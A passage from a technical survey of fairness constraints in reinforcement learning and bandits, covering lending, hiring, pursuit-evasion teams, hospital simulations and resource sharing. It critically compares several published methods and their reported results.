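4. Read off the chances along the estimated boundary and extend them to all possible applicants. On the side where approval pays, each person gets the highest chance the limits allow, and on the other side the lowest.
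5. Use this policy until the number of cases has doubled, then repeat from step 2.

Because of the doubling, the algorithm solves at most 15 linear programs for 32,768 cases. Every policy it uses, including the initial coin flip, satisfies the Lipschitz limit exactly.

After step 1, the algorithm needs no deliberate exploration because the gradual policy sometimes approves people just below the boundary, and their repayments show whether the boundary is in the right place. A lender with a sharp cut-off would get this evidence only if it made some of these loans on purpose.

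This fails if nobody applies from the region where the policy randomises, which can happen when the characteristics are categories such as job type. For those cases, Xue and colleagues have a second algorithm that chooses actions using the most favourable of a range of reward estimates consistent with the data, so it tries actions for which it has little data. Each update requires solving 4(d + 1)² linear programs, where d is the number of characteristics, or 64 for three characteristics.

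### Why more characteristics slow learning down

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of both algorithms over T cases grows like √T when there are at most three characteristics, which is also the usual rate without a fairness condition. With d characteristics, where d is at least four, regret grows faster, like T^((d−2)/(d−1)).

| Recorded characteristics | Regret grows like | Cases needed to halve the average regret |
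|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | √T | 4 times as many |
| 4 | T^(2/3) | 8 times as many |
| 6 | T^(4/5) | 32 times as many |
| 12 | T^(10/11) | 2,048 times as many |

The slowdown comes from having to learn who applies. A policy that only maximises profit has to learn just which action is more profitable for each person, and in this model that depends on d + 1 numbers. The best gradual policy also depends on how many people are on each side of the boundary, since a surplus of good risks just above it justifies raising the chances of everyone nearby.

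With one characteristic, the boundary is a single point, and the lender has to choose one chance of approval for it. With two, the boundary is a line, and the best chance can vary along it. For example, most older applicants near the boundary may be slightly good risks, while most younger ones may be slightly bad risks. With four characteristics, the boundary has three dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten parts gives 1,000 regions, and the lender needs enough applicants in each to compare the two sides.

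Xue and colleagues prove that no learner that always obeys the condition can beat these rates in the worst case. For the proof, they measure distance by adding up the differences in each characteristic, and they assume L is below 1. They keep the rewards fixed and vary only how many people are just above or below the boundary in each region. Two populations can then look almost the same in the data but have different best policies.

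A lender may be able to avoid much of this delay by using an archive of old applications. The slow part depends on applicants' files, not on whether they repaid, so the archive would help even without repayment records.

### Simulations and real records

Simulations with one to four characteristics confirmed the cost formula. For L between 3 and 10, the cost fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/L², and for L below 0.1 it stayed close to the cost of treating everyone the same.

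In the learning tests, regret grew roughly like √T even with four characteristics, where the worst case is T^(2/3). Xue and colleagues suspect these tests were too easy, because the populations were symmetrical and the best chance was one half everywhere on the boundary. They then built a harder test with a six-category characteristic whose frequencies varied from place to place, and regret grew like T^0.65, close to the worst case.

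They also ran the algorithm on the Adult census records and on a jobs dataset, where it predicted whether people were employed. Each of the two possible predictions was an action, and a correct prediction earned a reward of 1. After 32,768 cases, loosening the consistency constraint by raising L from 0.25 to 4 increased accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% on the census records and from 54.0% to 57.5% on the jobs data.

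The census result is weak evidence of how much consistency reduces performance, because the strictest policy did no better than predicting a low income for everyone, and the loosest did only slightly better. Xue and colleagues also compressed the 12 characteristics in the census data and the 11 in the jobs data into three summary measures, just below the number at which learning slows. This makes the problem manageable, but the policy then treats two people as similar if their summary measures are similar, even if their full records differ.

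### Applicants who come at different times

Each policy the algorithm uses is consistent, but the lender replaces one policy with another as it learns. Someone with a poor file who applies in the coin-flip phase has an even chance of a loan, while an identical person who applies a month later may have no chance. Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, ask how consistent a learner should be over time.

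They study decisions that can be larger or smaller, such as the size of a loan, where everyone affected agrees that more is better. Write x₁ for what an earlier applicant got, x₂ for what a later one gets, d for the distance between them, and K for a constant that plays the part of L. Gupta and Kamble define two conditions:

- fairness across time: |x₂ − x₁| ≤ K × d
- fairness in hindsight: x₂ ≥ x₁ − K × d

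Suppose a bank lent someone £5,000 in January, and K × d is £500 for a similar applicant in June. Fairness across time requires the June loan to be between £4,500 and £5,500. Fairness in hindsight requires at least £4,500 and sets no upper limit. The January borrower may feel cheated if the June applicant gets £9,000, but at the time of the January loan, nobody similar had received more.

Fairness across time makes learning nearly useless. In Gupta and Kamble's example, a bank enters a new market knowing only each applicant's age, not whether younger or older people default more. Whatever it lends to the first 18-year-old, it must lend to every later one. A small loan means missing profit on all of them if they turn out to be good borrowers, while a large loan means losing money on all of them if they don't. The bank can learn which loan size would have been better but can't switch to it,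 so its regret grows in proportion to the number of applicants. Allowing larger differences in treatment as time passes doesn't help when applicants are identical, because the distance between them is zero.

A bank can satisfy fairness in hindsight and still learn who repays, as long as it starts with small loans. Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration, first lends everyone the same small amount, ε. When the evidence clearly favours one hypothesis about who repays, it switches to the best Lipschitz rule that gives everyone at least ε, so no one gets less than an identical earlier applicant.

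The bank has to choose ε carefully. Almost everyone repays a tiny loan, so the bank learns little from tiny loans about who would default on a large one. But if it starts with large loans, it must go on offering them to people it knows will default. Suppose the information from each loan shrinks like ε^M as ε falls. The bank then needs about log T/ε^M applicants to learn who defaults, and afterwards the floor costs it about ε on each remaining applicant. The two losses balance when ε is about 1/T^(1/(M+1)), so regret is roughly T^(M/(M+1)) × log T. With M = 1 and a million applicants, the bank should start at about a thousandth of its largest loan. If small loans are as informative as large ones, regret grows only like log T, as Gupta and Kamble (2018) show in an earlier version of the paper.

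The same approach could work for a lender that decides only yes or no, if it treats the chance of approval as the amount. Approving the first applicants by coin flip, as Xue and colleagues do, would violate fairness in hindsight, because every later applicant would need at least a 50% chance of approval. Starting with a 1% chance for everyone would set a much lower floor, but the lender would see only about one repayment result per 100 applicants.

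Gupta and Kamble compare fairness in hindsight to legal precedent, where a court's ruling binds later cases but seldom reopens earlier ones. They also cite research in which customers judged a price by what the seller had charged before. They reject treating time as one more difference between applicants, since a bank could then treat someone worse than an earlier applicant merely because time had passed.

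That argument makes sense when nothing else has changed. But fairness in hindsight means that terms for identical applicants can never get worse, so a bank could not tighten its lending after a recession. The mathematical model avoids this problem by assuming that the same kinds of people keep applying and their chances of repaying stay the same. It also assumes that the bank starts with a finite list of hypotheses about who repays, one of which is right.

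The condition puts the burden of learning on whoever applies first. If the bank opens in one city before the others, everyone in that city gets the small loans, and people elsewhere benefit from what the bank learned.

### Never favouring the worse option

Another approach forbids a learner from favouring one option over another unless the favoured option is better. Joseph and colleagues proposed this meritocratic standard for bandits in 2016. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2017) extended it to decisions that affect later situations, measuring an action's quality by its total expected reward in the long run. If action a is at least as good as action b, the learner must be at least as likely to choose a. The learner must, with high probability, meet this standard in every round, because Jabbari and colleagues think a policy allowed to be unfair while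 learning could badly mistreat the people it learns from.

An employer may have two candidates, one slightly better than the other. The meritocratic standard requires the employer to give them equal chances until it has good evidence that one is better, and then allows it to choose that one every time. The Lipschitz condition requires similar chances even when the employer knows who is better, but it allows the employer to act on a guess from the start, provided that the guess changes gradually from person to person.

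The meritocratic standard doesn't reduce the reward a policy can earn once learning is over, because some optimal policy always satisfies it. It reduces reward only while the learner waits for evidence, and Jabbari and colleagues show that this wait can be extremely long. In their example, the learner moves along a row of n situations, or states. Moving right takes it one step along the row, and moving left sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1.

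Until the learner reaches the last state, it has no evidence that either direction is better, so the constraint requires it to move left or right with probability 1/2 each. To reach the end of a row of 20 states, it must move right 19 consecutive times, which takes about 1.05 million steps on average. A learner without the constraint could do it in 19 steps. For 30 states, the constrained learner needs over a billion steps on average. With n states and k actions, only one of which leads onward, the time grows like kⁿ.

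The row of states is like the situation of a firm that must recruit from an unfamiliar group for many rounds before it sees any benefit, and that loses all its progress if it goes back to its usual recruits even once. Few real problems are this extreme, but the example rules out any general guarantee of fast learning under this standard.

Jabbari and colleagues relaxed the standard in two ways. One lets the learner choose a worse action slightly more often than a better one, but this doesn't help enough. If the probabilities can differ by up to 0.1, the learner can move right 55% of the time, but it still needs about 190,000 steps to reach the end of a row of 20, and the time still grows exponentially with the length of the row.

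Ignoring small differences in quality does help. Under approximate-action fairness, the learner may favour a worse action if it is worse by no more than a chosen margin. Because the learner gives less weight to later rewards, a distant reward makes little difference at the start of the row of states, so the learner may favour moving right. It has to randomise only when the reward is close enough to matter. Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm, Fair-E3, whose learning time grows only polynomially with the number of states.

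The improvement only helps learners that don't look far ahead. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the learning time still grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), and this growth is provably unavoidable. With two actions, the exponential factor is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, when γ = 0.9, but it rises to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, when γ = 0.99, which makes learning impractical.

The meritocratic standard also permits some obvious discrimination. Jabbari and colleagues point out that a firm could hire from group A whenever A's candidate is better and toss a coin whenever B's candidate is better. The firm would never be more likely to hire the worse candidate, but B's candidates would still be rejected half the time when they were better.

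### Letting a hiring policy trade reward for fairness

A policy can also learn to maximise fairness alongside reward. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, object that the meritocratic standard defines quality by the decision-maker's reward, which may have little to do with fairness to the people affected. The standard would allow a card company to check more transactions from one continent just because fraud is more common there. They prefer to give the learner separate scores for reward, group fairness and individual fairness, and have it find many policies that balance the three differently. The people responsible can then choose among those policies instead of fixing the weights in advance.

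They tested this on simulated hiring. A policy saw up to 1,000 applicants, based on Belgian population statistics, and tried to build and maintain a strong team of 100. They used two measures of individual fairness. The neighbour measure, like the one that Pérez-Peralta and colleagues used, compares each decision with those on the five most similar applicants. The pairwise measure compares all pairs of recent applicants:

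score = −1 + average of [s(i, j) − D(i, j)],

where D is the difference between the policy's probabilities for two people and s is their closeness, which is 1 for identical files and near 0 for very different ones.

The pairwise measure has a serious flaw. A policy's decisions don't change how close two applicants are, so the policy can improve its score only by reducing D, and reducing D improves the score just as much when the two have nothing in common. A policy that gives everyone the same chance therefore always gets the best possible score. The Lipschitz condition permits such a policy but doesn't rank it above others.

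The table shows how far representative policies fell short of the best possible score on each measure, so 0 is perfect. A standard learner that did not account for fairness had the best reward, 46.5.

| Policy trained for | Reward | Statistical parity, men and women | Pairwise measure | Neighbour measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 to 5 | 1.1 to 8.2 | 119 to 135 | 83 to 92 |
| Statistical parity only | 34 to 42 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 53 to 144 | 53 to 89 |
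| Pairwise measure only | 32 to 42 | 1.1 to 9.0 | 31 to 37 | 51 to 84 |
| Neighbour measure only | 30 to 35 | 0.1 to 1.2 | 102 to 112 | 0.2 to 3.0 |

Cimpean and colleagues conclude that group fairness does not necessarily imply individual fairness, or the reverse, and these figures support that conclusion. One policy hired men and women at almost exactly the same rate but had a worse pairwise score than any of the policies trained for reward alone. Another policy, trained on the pairwise measure, had a wider gap between men and women than any of the reward-only policies.

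The two individual measures also conflict, as policies with almost perfect neighbour scores did badly on the pairwise measure. Cimpean and colleagues point out that the neighbour measure uses only decisions, while the pairwise measure uses the probabilities behind them. A policy might reject two applicants even though its probability of rejection was 55% for one and 95% for the other.

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* describes the loss of reward as minor, but the losses in the hiring results were large. The learner optimised reward together with one group fairness measure and one individual fairness measure, comparing each applicant with the last 1,000. Its representative policies had rewards between 17 and 49 below the best reward of 46.5. The policy with the smallest loss had a reward over a third below the best and roughly halved the neighbour score's shortfall.

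Some of that loss probably comes from the search rather than from fairness. When trained on reward alone, the same type of learner got within 5 of the best reward. Those policies would still be among the options when fairness counts too, since no others earn as much, yet the search with three goals found nothing close to them. A better search might find fair policies that lose less reward.

In another test, Cimpean and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 to the reward for men, to imitate a biased employer. To their surprise, individual fairness improved. Several of the resulting policies had no gap in hiring rates, in error rates or between neighbours, but their rewards were well below the best. A policy that makes the same decision about everyone would also have no gaps, so these policies may have been consistent only because they had stopped distinguishing between applicants.

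In the second simulation, of card fraud, the policy decided which transactions needed an extra identity check. No policy scored well on the neighbour measure, whatever its goal. A genuine purchase and a fraudulent one can look almost the same, so treating them alike means either missing the fraud or bothering an honest customer. The pairwise scores were better, but Cimpean and colleagues warn that they may be misleading, because most transactions are genuine and a policy that leaves nearly all of them unchecked appears consistent. The choice of distance mattered more than in hiring, and it changed how fair the same policies appeared on the pairwise measure.

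## Identical agents with unequal roles in trained teams

A lender's policy makes decisions about people outside the lender, whereas in a trained team the agents affected by the learned policies are also the ones learning them. Each agent's results depend on what its teammates have learned, and even identical agents can end up with very different shares of the team's reward.

### Three pursuers and one evader

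*Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated chase in which three identical pursuers try to catch one evader. At each step, every pursuer observes where the others are and picks a heading. The evader follows a fixed, unlearned rule that steers it away from the pursuers, through the widest gap between two of them when it can. A capture earns 50 points, and each step without one subtracts 0.1.

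Grupen and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each pursuer over 125,000 episodes. During training, they lowered the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4 while keeping the evader's at 1.0. A pursuer faster than the evader can catch it alone, but slower pursuers have to cooperate because a straight chase no longer works.

They learned to do so only when they shared the reward. When each pursuer was rewarded only for its own captures, the team's success dropped quickly once the pursuers' speed fell to 1.0, equal to the evader's. The team still performed well at 0.5 if every pursuer received the team's total reward.

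In the successful strategy, two pursuers herded the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. The third pursuer was no better suited to this role than the others, and which pursuer took it was settled during training. Small early differences probably reinforce themselves. If one pursuer is slightly better at closing in early on, the others get more reward by driving the evader towards it, which gives it more practice at captures.

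Teams can also become unequal without a shared reward. At speeds between 0.9 and 0.6, some individually rewarded teams became very unequal and performed badly at the task. One pursuer kept making captures, while the others never earned any reward and gradually stopped chasing effectively.

### One policy for all three

Grupen and colleagues' first remedy, Fairness through Equivariance (Fair-E), makes all three pursuers use the same network. They prove that this gives each pursuer the same distribution of rewards:

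1. With a shared network, two pursuers that swap places also swap actions. In symbols, π(σ·s) = σ·π(s), where s is the situation, σ is a swap and π gives everyone's actions. This property is called equivariance.
2. The pursuers are identical, so the environment responds to the swapped team just as it did to the original one. Every possible chase is therefore exactly as likely as the same chase with the two pursuers exchanged.
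3. Averaged over all starting positions, a pursuer's identity therefore has no effect on its chance of making a capture.

The proof assumes that the pursuers are identical and that their starting positions are exchangeable, meaning that no pursuer is more likely than another to start in any given place. If pursuer 3 always started nearest the evader, it could make most of the captures even with a shared network. Unlike the Lipschitz condition, the theorem doesn't cover agents that are almost equal, such as a pursuer 1% faster than its teammates.

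In tests at speed 1.0, Fair-E spread the captures evenly. At speeds below 0.9, its success rate fell much faster than that of pursuers with separate networks. Grupen and colleagues attribute this to the shared network, which they say prevents the pursuers from taking on roles. However, sharing a network rules out only roles tied to identity. A shared policy could still send the nearest pursuer to make the capture while the other two herd the target, but the pursuers evidently didn't learn to do this well enough.

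When two identical robots are equally far from a job that needs only one of them, a shared deterministic policy sends both or neither. If the policy instead has each robot decide by its own random draw, exactly one goes at most half the time. To reliably send exactly one, the robots need a common signal, such as a single coin toss that decides which one goes.

Avoiding arbitrary roles can help when agents have not trained together. In an example from *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022), two strangers each choose one of ten levers and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only one time in nine. Because the nine are interchangeable, an equivariant policy can't single one out, so both strangers learn to pick the tenth and reliably earn 0.9. A pair that had trained together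 could settle on one of the better levers and earn 1. Fixed roles in a team of robots carry a similar risk, since a replacement from another team may have learned the same role as a robot already on the team.

### A penalty for acting differently

Fair-E is all or nothing, so Grupen and colleagues also tried a softer version, Fair-ER, in which each pursuer keeps its own network but pays a penalty for acting differently from its teammates. Like the pairwise penalty on loan scores, it has a weight, λ. For two pursuers with headings θ₁ and θ₂, the penalty is

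λ × (1 − cos(θ₁ − θ₂)).

The penalty uses a cosine because headings wrap around at 360°. Headings of 359° and 1° are only 2° apart, but subtracting one from the other gives 358°. The penalty is zero for identical headings, 0.5λ for headings 60° apart and 2λ for opposite ones.

At speeds of 0.8 and above, the penalty made the teams fairer with little or no loss in captures. Below 0.8, larger penalty weights (λ) sharply reduced the success rate. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, teams were slightly less fair but maintained their success rate at speeds down to 0.7. With λ at 0.9 they did no better than Fair-E, and with λ at 1.0 they did worse.

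The form of the penalty may explain that last result. Two pursuers closing in on the evader from opposite sides need opposite headings, which incur the maximum penalty. Yet that behaviour is perfectly equivariant, because the pursuers would exchange headings if they exchanged places. A strong penalty therefore discourages the pursuers from surrounding the evader, while the hard constraint allows them to do so.

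Grupen and colleagues conclude that fairness does not reduce the performance of skilled teams but substantially reduces that of less skilled ones. They used speed as a proxy for skill, tested only one game, and had to tune λ by hand.

### What the fairness score measures

Team fairness is formally a group measure based on statistical parity. It is the mutual information between rewards and a sensitive attribute, which is zero if knowing the attribute doesn't help predict the reward. In the experiments, the attribute is each pursuer's identity, so every group has one member. When the agents are identical, the score therefore measures whether they can expect equal rewards.

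This score also means little without the team's success rate, because a team that rarely catches the evader looks fair however it divides the captures. If the same pursuer makes every capture and the team always succeeds, the mutual information between a pursuer's identity and whether it made the capture is 0.92 bits. If the team succeeds in only one hunt in ten, the mutual information falls to 0.05 bits, although the captures are just as unevenly divided. In the experiments, even the pursuers with separate networks looked fairer below a speed of 0.9, partly because they caught the evader less often.

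Counting captures also can't distinguish a helper from an idle agent, since both score zero. To tell them apart, Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, uses policies that first estimate facts people can understand, such as a teammate's position, and base their actions on those estimates. A researcher can overwrite an estimate and measure how much the team's performance falls. This revealed which agents were coordinating, which were lazy and, in a capture-the-flag game, which one attacked and which one defended.

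### Taking turns and sharing the reward

Unequal roles seem much less unfair if they rotate. Before each hunt, the three robots could draw lots to decide which of the three trained networks each one runs. The robots are identical, so the team would succeed as often as before, and each robot would make a third of the captures on average. This would achieve exact team fairness even at speed 0.5, where Fair-E does badly. Grupen and colleagues did not try it. The drop in team success they measured therefore comes from making the robots use one policy or act alike, which isn't necessary to give them equal chances.

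Drawing lots gives the robots equal chances, but their results would still differ somewhat. Over 30 captures, each robot would typically make about 10, give or take 2 or 3. Strict rotation would remove most of that variation, but neither method can equalise results if there is only one hunt.

A more basic objection is that the pursuers already share the reward. Each receives the team's total regardless of who made the capture, but the score depends on who made it. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, argue that fairness is irrelevant in fully cooperative teams for this reason. They measure fairness by multiplying the agents' expected rewards, so rewards of 10 and 1 give 10, while rewards of 3 and 3 give 9. If all agents always receive the same reward, the policy with the highest product is the one with the highest reward.

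That argument is right about rewards, but a role can have other consequences. One robot's battery may wear out sooner, or a human member of the team may be paid or promoted for captures. *AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that uneven workloads in hospitals raise mental and time demands by 25–40% and delay critical actions. It is hard to say who has been wronged when the pursuers are software and face no such consequences.

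### Penalising gaps between groups

More recent methods often deal with agents or people who differ. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, add a fairness penalty to PPO, a common learning algorithm that keeps each policy update small. In the version based on statistical parity, their method, Fair-PPO, penalises

α × |gap in past rewards| + β × |gap in expected future rewards|.

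Each gap is the difference between the average for those with a sensitive attribute and the average for everyone else. The past gap uses total rewards in the last episode, and the future gap uses the learner's predictions. La Malfa and colleagues tried 25 combinations of α and β.

In one test, three policies ran a simulated hospital with 300 arrivals a day. They chose wards for patients, assigned escorts and moved doctors between wards. The sensitive attribute was patients' impaired mobility, so fairness concerned the people the team served. FEN and SOTO are earlier methods for training fair teams.

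| Method | Patients treated per day | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

One setting reduced the gap by 3% with almost no loss in performance. Reducing it by 22% meant treating 35% fewer patients. SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as PPO, with a gap only a third larger, and patients with impaired mobility may well have preferred SOTO. The simulation is also far from a working hospital, since every method sent about half or more of the patients to the wrong ward.

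The second test was a berry-collecting game in which half of the agents could move only every other turn. In an earlier version of the paper, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that Fair-PPO cut the reward gap between slow and ordinary agents by up to 50–60%. But under the policy with the smallest gap, ordinary agents lost 56% of their rewards and slow agents lost 53%. A 55% cut to everyone's rewards would also shrink the gap by 55%, without changing the groups' relative positions. If ordinary agents had started with 100 points and slow agents with 80, they would have ended with about 44 and 38, and slow agents would have moved from 80% to about 85% of the ordinary agents' level.

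### Equal workloads

Ekpo and colleagues equalise work instead of rewards. In their simulation, three agents with different skills resuscitate a patient. They have to fetch a board, place it under the patient, perform chest compressions, fetch a mask and give rescue breaths, in that order. The reward is shared, and workload is the number of tasks that each agent completes. They measure balance with Jain's index,

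(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)² / [3 × (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)],

which is 1 if the workloads are equal and 1/3 if one agent does everything.

AdaFair-MARL sets a minimum for the index and varies the penalty's weight instead of keeping it fixed. The weight rises while the index is below the minimum and falls while the index is above it. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Full procedure completed | Jain's index | Episodes meeting the minimum |
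|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 0.33 | – |
| Fixed penalty, weight 30 | 90% | 0.47 | – |
| Minimum of 0.55 | 93% | 0.60 | 100% |
| Minimum of 0.65 | 90% | 0.64 | 100% |
| Minimum of 0.75 | 90% | 0.67 | 99% |
| Minimum of 0.85 | 86% | 0.93 | 99% |

Without a penalty, the index was near its minimum, so one agent did nearly all the counted work. Balancing the work did not make the team less successful, perhaps because idle agents are of little use in a procedure with so many steps.

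The last two columns are inconsistent, though. If 99% of episodes had an index of at least 0.75, the average could not be below 0.74, but Ekpo and colleagues report 0.67. The figures for a minimum of 0.65 have the same problem. Either the two columns come from different measurements or one of them is wrong. With a minimum of 0.85, the penalty's weight ended at its upper limit in every run, which suggests that the requirement was still hard to meet when training ended.

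### Helping whoever has least

Other methods change what the team maximises. A formula in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) subtracts points from an agent for being behind or ahead of its teammates, with a separate weight for each. In a team of three with rewards of 6, 0 and 0, the first agent loses 6 points times the weight for being ahead, and each of the others loses 3 points times the weight for being behind.

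Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead give less weight to an agent's gains when that agent already expects a high reward. At α = 0, the team maximises total reward, and as α grows, its worst-off member's gains get more weight. At α = 1, a small gain for an agent that expects 1 point counts four times as much as the same gain for an agent that expects 4. In two games about shared resources, higher values of α generally produced more equal rewards. When α exceeded 1, training became unstable because the whole team's learning depended on its weakest learners.

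### A band around the average

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, a paper for the AAMAS conference in May 2026, object that a single welfare score can improve while particular agents still get almost nothing. They allow each agent's result to differ from the team's average by a set percentage and count only the excess beyond that band. Their measure is

½ × Σ |excess of agent i − average excess|,

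and the algorithm raises a penalty whenever the measure exceeds a limit.

In one test, four agents competed for a single server. If they kept it fully used and split it evenly, each would get a share of about 0.25.

| Method | Server use | Smallest share | Largest share | Inequity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 20.2 |
| COMA | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 17.6 |
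| COMA with the new penalty | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 10.5 |
| FEN | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 10.9 |
| FEN with the new penalty | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 7.4 |
| WQMIX | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| WQMIX with the new penalty | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 9.1 |

Nguyen and colleagues report that the penalty generally reduced inequity by 20% to 60% without lowering the team's performance. Even in the best result for a busy server, one agent still got about ten times as much as another. WQMIX looked almost perfectly fair because its agents left the server idle most of the time, yet its worst-off agent got a larger share than the worst-off agent under any other method in the table.

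The measure is also flawed because the excess ignores whether an agent is above or below the average. Suppose four agents get 20, 20, 0 and 0, with a band of 20%. Each is 10 away from the average and has an excess of 8 outside the band, so the measure is zero, its best possible value. If an agent with 20 gives 10 to an agent with 0, the results become 20, 10, 10 and 0, and the measure rises to 8. This contradicts Nguyen and colleagues' claim that such transfers never raise the measure. They do suggest measuring excess above and below the average separately, which would reveal the problem.

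### Similar agents or all agents

These methods differ in which agents they aim to make equal. Two ways of dividing rewards or tasks among two identical fast robots and one slow robot illustrate the difference.

| Test | Fast 10, fast 10, slow 5 | Fast 10, fast 0, slow 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the identical robots get the same? | yes | no |
| Gap between fast and slow averages (0 is best) | 5 | 0 |
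| Jain's index (1 is best) | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Excess outside a 20% band (0 is best) | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The first test, which applies Grupen and colleagues' idea to the two fast robots, is the only one restricted to similar agents. It allows the slow robot to get less. Fair-PPO's statistical-parity penalty is lower for the second division, in which one fast robot gets nothing, because it compares only group averages. La Malfa and colleagues also have a version that compares groups within each category of a legitimate factor, such as a patient's medical priority. This is closer to comparing similar agents, but it still uses averages.

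The first division does better on both Jain's index and the band, but both still count the slow robot's smaller share as a defect because they are designed to equalise shares. Methods that favour the worst-off also count it as a defect. Nguyen and colleagues justify this by assuming that all agents are equally entitled, which is reasonable for four identical users of a server but harder to defend for Ekpo and colleagues' medical team, whose members have different skills. *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (2025), which introduced the simulation Ekpo and colleagues use, adds a second penalty for giving tasks to agents poorly suited to them. This accounts for a relevant difference between the agents, although the first penalty still pushes them all towards the same number of tasks.
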